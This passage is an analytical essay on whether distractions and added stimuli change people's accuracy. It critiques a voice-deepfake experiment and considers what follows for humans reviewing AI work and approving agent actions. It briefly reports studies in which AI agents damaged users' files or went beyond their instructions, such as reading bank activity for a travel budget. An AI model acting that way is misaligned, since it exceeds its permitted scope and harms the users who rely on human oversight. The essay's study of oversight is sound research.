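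The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. When they consulted the assistant and it was wrong, they followed it 72% of the time under the limit and 75% without it. But they were less likely to reject the wrong advice and solve the puzzle themselves, which they did in only 6% of such cases under the limit, compared with about 20% across all the studies. Some of them ran out of time, and an unanswered puzzle counted as wrong.

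In the third study, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave gave one group 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after each puzzle whether they were right. This group rejected the assistant's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other group. Paying people and telling them about their mistakes can evidently make them more independent, although this group still followed most of the wrong advice.

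The study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. The group's accuracy on the puzzle without the assistant also rose, from 42% to 64%, which is more than the 15 points they gained on puzzles where the assistant was wrong. They may have become better at the puzzles rather than at reviewing AI, by learning that the obvious answer is usually wrong. That would help them whether the obvious answer came from the assistant or from their own intuition.

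People who trusted AI more also followed its wrong answers more often, and people who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed them less often. The researchers did not vary trust or ability, so these are only associations, but they fit the view that a reviewer's knowledge and attitudes matter even when nothing else competes for their attention.

A larger trial is testing how difficulty affects people's use of advice. Cao plans to give about 600 people in China and the United States eight problems each, some easy and some hard, with AI recommendations that are sometimes wrong. If wrong advice hurts performance more on hard problems, that would suggest people rely on AI more when thinking for themselves takes more effort. The trial is due to end in February 2027, and its registry entry gives no results.

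### How distraction could work through the same causes

Poor knowledge, misplaced trust and low motivation do not rule out distraction as a cause of missed errors, because a second task could make each of them more harmful. A busy reviewer has more reason to accept a plausible answer and less time to learn how to test it properly. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed one person who became "more mindless" when rushing, because the priority was to get the work done, and another who associated careless use of AI with being tired. It would be hard to tell whether their missed errors came from a lack of time or a lack of motivation, since being short of time made them less motivated.

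There is some sign of this in the prescribing experiment too. Students spent about 34% of their time on references when the list was short and 20% when it was long, perhaps because they tried to keep the extra work manageable. But with the long list they were about as likely to open the reference for the dangerous drug, and they made no more omission errors. Lyell and colleagues suggest that more demanding competing tasks in a real clinic might have produced a different result.

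Small effects on several steps can also add up. In the coding study, 26 of the 71 attempts succeeded because the person made an extra check, aimed it at a relevant risk, produced evidence of the defect, recognised what it meant and fixed the code. (Two others succeeded in different ways.) If a second task made a person one tenth less likely to complete each of these five steps, these successes would fall to 26 × 0.9⁵, or about 15, and the other attempts would rise from 45 to 56. It would be fair to say both that most of those 56 had nothing to do with the second task, since 45 would have occurred without it, and that the second task eliminated about two fifths of the reviewers' successes.

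The two views still differ on who would benefit from fewer distractions. Skilled reviewers have more to lose from distraction, because beginners would miss many of the defects anyway. But Sweller's account of expertise suggests that skilled reviewers recognise familiar patterns with little effort, which would leave them more capacity for the message. Researchers could test this by giving programmers of different skill levels a second task during review.

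## What the voice-deepfake experiment shows about a second stimulus

Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026) reported in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* that thirty people were better at telling cloned voices from real ones when they also had news footage to look at. The same people did about as well while watching for digits as when they only listened. The experiments with background music and a radio show did not establish that people detect more when they have something extra to listen to.

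The researchers were interested in fake news videos in which a newsreader's cloned voice plays over stock footage, so that no face gives the fake away. They collected at least an hour of speech by each of four newsreaders from NBC and the BBC and trained a voice-cloning program on it. The cloned clips used the same words as the real ones, so listeners had to judge by the sound alone. The researchers also edited out glitches and matched the volume of the clips.

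Each participant first heard a real sample of every newsreader's voice. They then judged 24 clips, each 11 to 15 seconds long, while only listening, and another 24 while also doing the digit task. In that task, a new digit appeared on a screen every 0.8 seconds, and participants pressed a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Some participants did the digit task in the first half of the experiment and others in the second. After each clip, participants said whether the voice was real, gave a reason and rated their confidence.

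Immediately afterwards, everyone judged eight news videos, four with real voices and four with clones. The footage illustrated the story without showing the newsreader.

| Condition | Clips per person | Average accuracy | p-value against listening alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening alone | 24 | 68% | |
| Listening with the digit task | 24 | 66% | 0.6 |
| Listening with news footage | 8 | 75% | 0.03 |

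Accuracy with the footage was also significantly higher than with the digit task (p = 0.005).

### How much harm the digit task could have done

The two-point loss with the digit task could be due to chance, but the experiment could easily have missed a larger loss. With 30 people, a p-value of 0.6 means the difference was about 0.53 times its standard error, so the standard error was about 2 ÷ 0.53, or 3.8 points. The 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors either way, from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 6.

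That estimate is rough because it starts from rounded averages. The spread of scores in each condition (standard deviations of 12 and 13 points) and the correlation between them (0.32) give a smaller standard error of 2.7 points and an interval from a 7-point loss to a 3-point gain. In the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, counting digits lowered overall accuracy by about 4.5 points, well inside both intervals. If the digit task had lowered accuracy as much here, an experiment of this size would have had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting it. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other.

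Gohsen and colleagues suggest that the digit task may have been too easy to interfere with listening. The participants' ratings support this. Only 11 of the 30 found listening alone easier, 13 found the two conditions equally difficult, and 6 found listening easier with the digits. The task was also easier than a standard 1-back task, because people only had to remember whether the last digit was a 1.

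The researchers argue against this explanation by pointing out that people who did better on the digits tended to do slightly worse on the voices (a correlation of −0.19), as would happen if the two tasks shared a limited supply of attention. But the correlation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), and comparing different people is a poor way to look for such a trade-off, because someone with good concentration may do well at both tasks even if doing one makes them worse at the other. A better test would need scores on the digit task alone, which the researchers did not collect.

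Another possibility is that a second stimulus or task helps some people focus. Gohsen and colleagues cite research on background music and the accessory stimulus effect, in which an irrelevant signal speeds up reactions. This could explain the gain with footage, but the researchers acknowledge that it would not explain why some people did so much worse than others while doing the digit task.

They also suggest that the two tasks may not compete at all, because watching for digits uses working memory and judging a voice depends mainly on hearing. The two-point difference would then be noise. This could also explain why digit counting did measurable harm in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues, where people had to look at the digits and the faces at the same time. But the counting was also harder, so the comparison can't show whether the harm came from the difficulty or from both tasks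 relying on sight.

An average can hide gains for some people and losses for others. With the digit task, the standard deviation of people's scores rose from 17 to 24 points on fakes but fell from 19 to 14 on real voices. If the task had helped some people and hurt others, or made some readier to call a voice fake and others less ready, scores on real voices should have spread out too. Chance is a reasonable explanation for the wider spread on fakes, since each person heard only about a dozen fakes in each block and a simple test comparing the two spreads on fakes gives a p-value of about 0.07.

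The digit task may have had one benefit, a slightly closer link between people's confidence and whether they were right. The correlation between the two was 0.17 when people did the task and 0.06 when they only listened. When they only listened, they were right 60% of the time even on clips for which they gave the lowest possible confidence rating. The difference between the correlations is just significant (p = 0.035) if every judgement counts as independent. But each person made 24 judgements per block, so the judgements aren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than the p-value implies. Even a correlation of 0.17 means that confidence accounts for only about 3% of the variation in whether people were right.

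### How solid the gain with footage is

The video block added footage, but it also always came last, after participants had judged 48 clips by the same four newsreaders. Their accuracy had risen from 65% in the first block to 68% in the second, whichever condition came first. Gohsen and colleagues note that this rise was not significant (p = 0.2), but its 95% interval runs from a 2-point fall to an 8-point rise, so they can't rule out learning.

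If accuracy had kept rising at the same rate, it would have been about 3.5 points higher in the video block than the average for the first two blocks, which is half of the reported gain. But the rise might not have continued. Each of the 24 passages had a real and a cloned version, so people in the second block were probably hearing the same passages again in the other version, and some may have remembered how they sounded before. The videos used new passages, so this advantage would have disappeared.

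Estimates of how much practice helps vary across other studies. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, analysed an online game in which people judged voice recordings. Players were right 67% of the time in their first five rounds and 71% after more than 15, with no further improvement after about 20. Some of that rise may have come from weaker players giving up. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, found that accuracy rose by 0.12 points with each clip in their first experiment, almost exactly the same rate as between the first two blocks in the voice-deepfake experiment.

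In both of those studies, people learned the right answer after each clip, but Gohsen and colleagues do not mention giving such feedback. In the preprint of their paper, Groh and colleagues describe three experiments in which people judged clips as real or fake without feedback. Accuracy rose over the session in one and did not measurably change in the other two. In *Warning*, Mai, Bray and colleagues (2023) found that hearing examples of fake speech beforehand helped only slightly. Practice therefore plausibly caused some of the gain with footage, but probably not all of it.

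Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling the Mind Twice*, had a similar problem with test order. They had 110 people judge one set of videos twice, with feedback, and then do the same with another set. Accuracy improved by four points more on the second set. The researchers declined to attribute this difference to the videos, because practice, tiredness or something carried over from the first set could also have caused it. The same caution applies to footage that always comes last.

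Eight clips per person also give a very noisy score. Someone who is right 75% of the time will get all eight right about one time in ten. The variance of a proportion p based on n judgements is p(1 − p) ÷ n, so the standard error of the difference between the video block and listening alone, averaged over 30 people, is:

√[(0.68 × 0.32 ÷ 24 + 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 8) ÷ 30] ≈ 0.033

Chance variation in individual judgements alone gives the gain a standard error of 3.3 points, and the video block contributes more than two thirds of the variance. The reported gain is about twice the standard error, or roughly 17 extra correct answers out of 240. The p-value of 0.03 implies a 95% confidence interval from less than one point to about 13 points.

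The small number of clips also makes it hard to say whether the result would hold for other recordings. The researchers made only 16 video clips, from eight news videos, and each person judged half of them. The significance test accounts for chance differences between participants but not between clips. These 16 may have been easier to judge than the 48 sound clips.

Some clips can be much harder to judge than others. In one experiment in the preprint by Groh and colleagues, accuracy on individual sound-only speeches ranged from 41% to 92%, with a standard deviation of about 13 points after allowing for sampling error. If the newsreader clips varied as much, the choice of clips would give the difference a further standard error of about 3.8 points, and the p-value would rise from 0.03 to about 0.16. Political speeches probably vary more in difficulty than news reports, because listeners can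 also consider whether the politician would say such a thing. But even half as much variation would raise the p-value to about 0.06. Researchers can account for variation between clips, as Hashmi and colleagues did by allowing errors to cluster by video as well as by person.

All the clones also came from one program. Müller and Choong found that people caught 61% of the fakes made by commercial voice services but 77% of those made with another common type of system. A benefit found with one program's clones may not appear with clones that are much harder or easier to spot.

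The researchers compared the video block with two other conditions, so there were two chances of a false positive. The strict Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons, so 0.005 becomes 0.01 and 0.03 becomes 0.06. The Holm method, which Gohsen and colleagues used elsewhere in their analysis, doubles only the smaller p-value, so both stay below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the comparison between listening alone and the digit task also counts, Holm too raises 0.03 to 0.06.

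The difference between the video block and the digit task remains significant after all of these corrections, but it is less informative. People in the video block had footage to watch and no digits to respond to, so either change could have helped them. Comparing the video block with listening alone is a better test of the footage's effect, but that difference is barely significant.

### Whether the footage kept people alert

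The experiment doesn't establish that the gain was a vigilance benefit, with the footage keeping listeners from drifting off. Participants did not have a long watch for rare events. The eight videos lasted two minutes at most, half of them contained fakes, and participants answered questions after each one. The researchers did not report whether accuracy fell during a block, so they can't show that the footage prevented a decline.

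Participants may still have been bored after 48 sound clips. If so, the videos could have revived their interest, either because the pictures helped them concentrate or simply because the task had changed. An extra block of new sound clips without footage would have helped distinguish these possibilities, especially if some participants had done it before the videos and others after.

The reasons people gave for their verdicts are inconclusive. They cited similar things with and without footage, such as odd pronunciation, a flat tone or an uneven pace. But at least one participant said that the footage made a clip more credible, and called the voice real for that reason. That kind of influence would make people miss more fakes.

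### When pictures carry evidence

People often detect fakes better with sound and pictures than with sound alone, but the pictures usually contain evidence about whether the recording is real. In the first experiment by Groh and colleagues, 501 people judged real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. They were right 57% of the time with a transcript, 64% with a silent video, 81% with sound and 86% with sound and video.

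In a later experiment with cloned voices, accuracy was 65% with sound alone and 74% with sound and video. The nine-point gain was similar to the one with news footage, but software had altered the speakers' lips to fit the fabricated words, so viewers could check the mouth movements for flaws as well as the voice.

Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good As A Coin Toss*, found a much smaller advantage when they tested 1,276 people under conditions resembling an online feed. Participants were right about 54.5% of clips with sound and pictures and 53.7% of clips with sound alone. (Studies differ in their measures as well as their clips, which makes their results hard to compare, as Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, found when they reviewed 40 of them.)

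Cooke and colleagues suggest that people use both sight and hearing to understand speech, so they can notice flaws in either. Their participants did better on clips in which both the sound and the picture were synthetic (49%) than on those in which only the picture was (43%). This fits their explanation, because the fully synthetic clips could have flaws in both.

Lacking access to one channel may also affect accuracy. In *What I See is What I Hear*, Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) found that hearing people judged 88% of audiovisual clips correctly, compared with 76% for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. The gap came mainly from real clips that deaf and hard-of-hearing participants took for fakes. Even with both channels, people still make systematic errors with audiovisual clips, according to *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026).

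The news footage should not have helped participants tell real voices from cloned ones, because it showed no faces and accompanied both. Still, editors fit pictures to a narration, so a clone reading the same words at a different pace could have fallen out of step with the footage. The real clips also kept their original soundtracks, which may have included faint background noise that the clones lacked. But the reasons participants gave do not suggest that they relied on such clues.

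The closest comparison is another experiment in the preprint by Groh and colleagues, in which 206 people decided whether they were hearing a president or a voice actor delivering the same speech. Some clips had only sound, while others paired either voice with genuine video of the speech. Overall accuracy was about 80% with or without the video. The table compares the two experiments. Clones and actors both count as fakes, and d′ and c are calculated from the group averages.

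| Voices | Condition | Fakes caught | Real voices wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsreaders | No footage | 63% | 30% | 0.86 | 0.10 |
| Newsreaders | News footage | 71% | 22% | 1.33 | 0.11 |
| Presidents | Sound only | 85% | 24% | 1.72 | −0.17 |
| Presidents | Genuine video | 75% | 16% | 1.68 | 0.17 |

(The first row combines listening alone with the digit task.)

With the newsreaders, sensitivity was higher in the video block and the criterion hardly differed. With the presidents, video barely changed sensitivity but made people more reluctant to call a voice fake. They caught fewer actors and wrongly flagged fewer real voices, so the two changes cancelled out in the overall score.

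This is some evidence against the idea that people generally listen better when they have something to watch. It is not a direct replication, because the impostors were human actors instead of clones and the videos showed the speaker's face, which may have made any voice seem to belong to it. Footage that doesn't show a face could still help people concentrate without making the voice more believable.

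### What a follow-up would need to test

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment. Gohsen and colleagues plan to repeat it with much harder second tasks and to add a simulated social media feed where participants scroll past other posts and advertisements. They also suggest varying the voice-cloning program and how well listeners know the speaker.

Harder tasks would help show whether the digit task was too easy, but they would not explain the gain with footage. To test that gain, researchers would need to play each recording with footage for some people and without it for others, and vary which condition comes first. The gain would probably be smaller than seven points, because small studies tend to exaggerate the effects that reach significance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain half that size, they would need about 110 people, each judging 24 clips with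 footage and 24 without. They would need more people if the effect of the footage varies from clip to clip.

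## Whether the deepfake result carries over to reviewing AI work

Even if the news footage did help people tell cloned voices from real ones, it wouldn't follow that programmers should review code with a video or music playing. The result carries over to AI review only if the added stimulus doesn't use the mental resources that the review needs, checking AI work takes the same kind of judgement as recognising a cloned voice, and the reviewer has attention to spare. The last condition matters because a stimulus that keeps a bored person alert adds to the mental load of someone who is already busy.

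### Which tasks compete

Kahneman's idea of a single supply of effort can't easily explain why some pairs of tasks interfere with each other much more than others. The psychologist Christopher Wickens compared more than 50 studies of people doing two things at once and found that making one task harder sometimes didn't worsen performance on the other. This makes sense if the two tasks use separate resources.

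Wickens, in *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* (2008), divides these resources in four ways. Perceiving and thinking use different resources from choosing and making a response. Verbal material uses different resources from spatial material, and hearing uses different ones from sight. Within sight, focal vision, which people use to read and recognise objects, is separate from ambient vision, which they use to sense movement and orientation. The more of these resources two tasks share, the more they should interfere with each other.

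Wickens also describes a way to score a pair of tasks. Each task gets 0 points if people can do it automatically, 1 if it is easy and 2 if it is difficult. The pair gets another point for each of the four divisions in which both tasks use the same resource, so the total runs from 0 to 8. A rough scoring of three pairs looks like this.

| Pair | Demand | Stage | Verbal or spatial | Sense | Visual channel | Total |
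|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a voice, with silent footage | 2 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reviewing code, with messages to answer | 2 + 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Reviewing code, with instrumental music | 2 + 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Judging a voice is difficult, while the footage scores 0 for demand because nobody has to do anything with it. The two overlap only in that people have to perceive both. Code and messages overlap in every way, since both are verbal and people read both with focal vision. Instrumental music overlaps with code about as little as the footage overlaps with the voice.

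Some of these scores are debatable. Footage that people follow closely should score 1 for demand instead of 0, and music with lyrics would add a point for verbal material. Neither change would bring the total close to the score for messages. So we can infer very little from the deepfake result about reviewers who answer messages, but this test doesn't rule out the comparison with instrumental music.

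The same scoring fits the two experiments with digits. Watching for a 3 after a 1 while judging a voice scores 5, because the second task was easy and the two tasks shared only the perceptual stage and verbal material. Counting odd digits shown over a video of a face scores 7, because the counting was hard and people had to look at both. As the model predicts, counting measurably hurt performance and the easier task did not, though it is easy to choose scores that fit when the results are already known.

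But the model can't explain why footage would help. Its lowest score, 0, means no interference, so it never predicts that a second stimulus will improve performance. Wickens adds that overlap matters mainly when two tasks together demand more than the person can supply. People with capacity to spare should do about equally well whichever resources the tasks share. Any benefit from footage would need another cause, such as greater alertness.

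Wickens mentions two other effects that don't involve shared resources. Tasks can become confused when their material is similar, as when both involve digits. A reviewer tracking prices in the code might therefore have particular trouble with a message about a budget. Tasks can also help each other when they concern different features of the same object. The footage illustrated the newsreader's story, so the pictures and the voice may have worked together in a similar way, whereas background music has no such connection to the code.

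In a fuller version of the model, every pair of resources has its own conflict value. Horrey and Wickens, in *Multiple Resource Modeling of Task Interference in Vehicle Control* (2003), tested this version on 25 people in a driving simulator, who read back phone numbers that they heard, or saw on one of two displays. The model explained 85% of the variation in how much driving slowed their responses to the numbers, and 98% of the variation in how much the numbers slowed their reactions to hazards. The 98% figure comes from only three data points, and three unrelated points would fit a straight line that closely about one time in eleven.

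The model explained almost none of the variation in how well people kept their lane, apparently because they protected lane keeping from the second task. Their reactions to hazards suffered instead. Reviewers may do something similar. A busy programmer can get worse at noticing the occasional fault while still replying to colleagues and accepting changes at the usual rate, so nobody sees the decline until the missed faults turn up later.

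Horrey and Wickens also assume that two tasks interfere slightly by default, even when they have almost nothing in common. If they are right, instrumental music should slightly harm code review unless it also makes the reviewer more alert.

### Impressions and reasoning

People seem to judge voices largely by impression. In the experiment by Gohsen and colleagues, some participants put their verdicts down to a gut feeling, and others said the clip sounded different from the voice they remembered. By contrast, a reviewer who finds that code doesn't account for refunds has usually worked that out step by step.

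Some psychologists believe that these kinds of judgement depend on different mental systems. *The effects of concurrent verbal and visual tasks on category learning* (Miles and Minda, 2011) describes a theory in which a verbal system uses working memory to learn categories that follow a rule, while a nonverbal system learns categories that have no simple rule and doesn't need verbal working memory. On this theory, a second task that occupies verbal working memory should harm the learning of rule-based categories much more than the learning of categories without a simple rule.

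An experiment from 2001 supports this. Students learned to sort coloured figures that differed in four features. In the simple version, one feature decided the category. For example, figures on a blue background might belong to group A and figures on a yellow background to group B. In the complex version, a figure belonged to group A if at least two of three features matched that group. Students who mastered the complex version still couldn't state the rule.

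While sorting each figure, some students also had to remember two numbers, including which was larger in value and which was printed larger. The extra task greatly slowed their learning of the simple rule but did not significantly slow their learning of the complex one. If all learning drew on one limited supply of attention, learning the complex rule should have slowed at least as much.

The evidence for two systems is not decisive. The difference was clear for the first rules that students learned in the main session but not for the later ones. Critics also argued that a single system could produce the same pattern if the number task made it harder to concentrate on one feature, because the simple rule depends most on that concentration. The students were also learning new categories, with feedback after every figure, whereas a reviewer mostly applies existing knowledge and often gets no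 feedback. At best, the experiment suggests that a second task can leave judgements made by impression unharmed, but it gives no evidence that the task improves them.

Research on lie detection has produced that stronger claim. In *Are intuitive responses more accurate at detecting deception than deliberative responses?*, Albrechtsen predicted that people would detect lies better if they did a second task while watching a video of someone making a statement. Albrechtsen, Meissner and Susa reported in 2009 that they did. The idea is that deliberate thought can be worse than a first impression because people reason from false beliefs. For example, many people believe that liars avoid eye contact, but looking away is not a reliable sign of lying. In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* (2020), distrustful people became worse at recognising true statements, partly because they relied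 more on such beliefs.

If distraction stops people from using bad reasons, it could improve any judgement in which their reasons are worse than their instincts. But the related evidence has not held up well. *Unconscious processes improve lie detection* (2013) reported five experiments in which people were much better at judging lies after being kept from thinking about the evidence for a while. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, tried to replicate this in two experiments with 226 people.

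All participants watched eight videos of people describing a real or invented holiday. Some answered immediately, some after thinking about the videos for three minutes, and some after spending three minutes on a word-search puzzle. The table gives each group's average sensitivity.

| What people did before judging | d′, first experiment | d′, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Answered immediately | −0.10 | 0.31 |
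| Thought about the videos | −0.26 | 0.21 |
| Did a puzzle | −0.13 | 0.31 |

The differences were not significant in either experiment. In the first, people did worse than chance, perhaps because the actors had prepared their lies by rehearsing a true story. Moi and Shanks therefore made new videos with more reliable clues for the second experiment. Overall accuracy rose to 56%, but the puzzle still did not help. Their Bayes factors indicated that the results were about five times as likely if the puzzle made no difference as if it did.

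The puzzle came after the videos, so these experiments don't directly test the claim that a second task helps people while they are watching, though they do weaken the theory behind it. Another study casts doubt on the related idea that people judge better from brief glimpses. Albrechtsen had predicted that three five-second clips would be more useful than a whole three-minute statement. In *The impact of thin(ner) slicing on deception detection*, 262 people watched clips lasting from five seconds to full length, and the length made no significant difference to how well they told liars from honest people.

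Suppose that the 2009 result is nevertheless correct. How far it applies to AI review would still depend on what the reviewer is checking.

Checking a proof requires reasoning almost throughout. The reviewer has to remember earlier results and check whether the next line follows from them, and a false step can read as smoothly as a true one. An experienced mathematician may sense that something is wrong before finding the error, but that only helps them decide where to look.

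Summaries are a more mixed case. A reader who knows the subject may immediately notice an odd claim, but will usually have to check the source to confirm that it's wrong. If the summary leaves out an important qualification, no sentence will seem odd, so the reviewer will find the omission only by comparing the summary with the source.

Actions vary the most in how obvious their danger is. A command that deletes a whole folder looks alarming, and a reviewer might refuse it on sight, but other dangerous commands look routine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files. In 31 of them, a person approved an action based on a prompt that gave too little information. In one case, the agent asked to run an ordinary setup script. Approving it meant approving whatever code the script contained, so even a fully alert reviewer could not have seen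 the danger from the prompt alone.

An action can also be harmless in itself but go beyond what the person asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the participants' instructions. One was reading somebody's bank activity to help with a travel budget. That seems useful, so a person has to remember what the task allowed to notice the problem. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped.

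First impressions may even be misleading in AI review. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites studies in which people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. A nervous liar may give something away, but a language model can write a false sentence in the same confident tone as a true one. If a second task made reviewers rely more on their impressions, they would probably miss more faults, even if the same change helped people judge liars.

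Impressions are still useful for deciding when to reason. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 64% of the practitioners who answered questions about permissions said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. A stimulus that keeps people alert might help them notice something unexpected, but it could then distract them when they need to stop and think about it.

### Whether reviewers have attention to spare

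Records of what people do are better evidence about workload than surveys of how they feel. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and that 62% of users have at some point either switched off the checks or turned off prompts for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. Anthropic published these figures to support its new automatic checker, but they come from its logs rather than users' memories.

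The logs don't establish that people are overloaded, because people might also switch off prompts that are merely tedious. One developer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", and another said it was impossible to go through all the requests. A stream of nearly identical, nearly always harmless requests can be both too much to read and too dull to hold attention. Anthropic's testers refused less often as a long session went on, which could be due to either overload or tedium.

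*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* also describes users who have given up on prompts. In 80 of its 290 reports, the agent acted under automatic approval, which some people had chosen to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how common automatic approval is or how often it does harm.

Review also takes a lot of time outside programming. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 AI systems in use across 26 fields. Of these systems, 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. In 68%, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, so the people overseeing those systems can't leave them alone for long.

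A system's accuracy doesn't reliably predict how much reviewing it will need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. The first system therefore required about a third more reviews, or 96 more per 1,000 tasks.

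Running several agents at once adds the work of keeping track of them. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes interviews with 14 developers who regularly run agents in parallel. They have to notice when each session needs them, switch to it, and work out again what it was doing before the interruption. An interviewee in the study by Salerno and colleagues said that when agents delegate to other agents, "you can't really perceive" what the other agents are doing.

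Survey evidence on fatigue supports the same conclusion but is weaker. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 1,488 American workers by the consultancy BCG. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from it, and people who oversaw several agents were among those most at risk. But the 14% includes anyone who had ever felt this way, so it doesn't show how often they do. People with demanding jobs may also be both more tired and more likely to use several agents.

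Other evidence suggests that overseeing an agent is becoming less demanding. In a study of Anthropic's logs, the longest runs without human involvement exceeded 40 minutes, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users did so more often. Automatic checkers reduce the work further. At the payroll company Gusto, only about one session in ten included an action that Anthropic's checker blocked.

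Few people only watch such a session, though someone who did might well become bored. Nearly all the people Pu and colleagues interviewed switched to other work while an agent ran, so they had already used the attention that the agent freed. Music would be a third thing for them to attend to. The underload experiments studied people with little to do but monitor, who resemble a night-shift operator in a control room more than a programmer who is running three agents and answering email.

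Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseers are both overloaded and disengaged. While an agent runs, its user has to pursue their own goal, approve steps and follow a long record of the agent's actions, which grows faster than anyone can read it. When the agent rarely needs help, its user also becomes detached from the work and gradually loses the skill to judge it. Their position paper draws on other people's findings, many about older kinds of automation, and doesn't measure how often either problem occurs. They are mainly concerned with the loss of skill over long periods of use, which a stimulus that improved alertness for an hour wouldn't prevent.

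Workload can also vary a great deal within a shift. Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose submarine software that takes over some security alerts when the operator is overloaded. The intended user is a technician who tracks nearby vessels and plans the use of weapons while monitoring the security of a network of nearly a thousand devices.

Conklin and colleagues want to estimate the technician's workload from the submarine's existing records. Being near the surface, tracking more than 15 vessels or making three manoeuvres in an hour would count as high load, and running deep would count as low load. The technician would review more of the AI's reasoning in full during quiet periods and only the riskiest steps during busy ones. The same person could therefore have spare attention in the morning and none in the afternoon, so a stimulus that helped at one time could do harm at another.

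Conklin and colleagues also propose a different remedy for boredom, giving an underloaded person more reviewing to do. Unlike music, extra reviewing puts the spare attention to use. But nobody has tested the scheme, and they call their main claim, that the submarine's records can predict how well people review, "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result".

They also cite a survey in which ordinary security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or about one every 19 seconds around the clock, and couldn't deal with 67% of them. The survey is by Vectra AI, which sells security software and so has an interest in describing the problem as severe. But even at a quarter of that rate, boredom from having too little to do is unlikely to be the main difficulty.

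### Predictions for the three review jobs

The evidence suggests that the benefit in the deepfake experiment, if it is real, would carry over to very little AI review. The table gives the most likely effects of instrumental music and of messages that need answers, compared with no added stimulus.

| Review job | Instrumental music | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a finished output | Little change, or a small loss on faults that take several steps to find | Lower d′, especially with a deadline |
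| Approving actions | Little change | Fewer requests read, so fewer refusals of both dangerous and safe ones |
| Monitoring, with no other work | Little change early, perhaps higher d′ late in a long session | Lower d′ when faults pass quickly |

Music is most likely to help with monitoring, because the work can be dull and music interferes little with watching. Even this prediction is shaky, since music in Kiss and Linnell's experiment improved people's reported focus but didn't significantly improve their performance. Approving actions can be just as dull, but a reviewer listening to music still lacks any information the approval prompt leaves out.

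The prediction for messages is better supported. Messages compete with code for the same mental resources, and they give people a reason to skip checks. The main exception would be a very long, quiet period of monitoring, when a message might interrupt a daydream.

### An experiment that would test them

An experiment could test most of these predictions by having people review AI outputs that contain planted faults. Each person would review some outputs with no added stimulus, some with a passive stimulus such as instrumental music, and some while doing a demanding task such as answering messages on a fixed schedule. They would also answer messages without reviewing anything, as a baseline for that task. The order of the conditions would vary between people, and every output would appear in each condition for some participants.

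Some sessions would need to be short and others long, because underload should make little difference in the first ten minutes. Long sessions are also more realistic. According to Anthropic, people who use Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

The main outcome would be d′, because a higher hit rate could just mean that people flag more readily. When somebody catches every fault, d′ is infinite, so the researchers would need a correction like the one Moi and Shanks used, which adds half an item to the number of hits and one to the number of items. Somebody who caught all 24 faults would then have a hit rate of 24.5 ÷ 25, or 98%.

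This is difficult to test because faults have to be rare. If 5% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer has to see 24 ÷ 0.05 = 480 outputs in each condition to meet 24 faults. At 30 seconds per output, that takes four hours per condition, or 12 hours for all three. Testing short and long sessions separately would double this to 24 hours per person. If the outputs were code changes that took five minutes each to review, a single condition would take 40 hours.

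Even 24 faults don't give a precise score for one person. The variance of d′ is approximately:

H(1 − H) ÷ (n₁ × φ(z(H))²) + F(1 − F) ÷ (n₂ × φ(z(F))²)

n₁ is the number of faulty outputs, n₂ is the number of sound ones, and φ is the height of the bell curve at that point. For a reviewer with a hit rate of 70% and a false alarm rate of 20%, the first term is about 0.072 and the second about 0.004. The standard error is therefore about 0.28, which is larger than the loss of 0.26 that counting digits caused in the experiment by Josephs and colleagues. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from having only 24 faulty outputs, so adding sound ones would hardly reduce it.

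Averaging over people solves this. If a second task lowered everyone's d′ by 0.26, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting the loss with about 20 people who each completed both conditions. Detecting a benefit half that size would require more than 70 people, and both numbers would rise if the effect varied from person to person. Seventy people at 12 hours each would mean paying for 840 hours of reviewing, preferably by people skilled enough to catch the faults.

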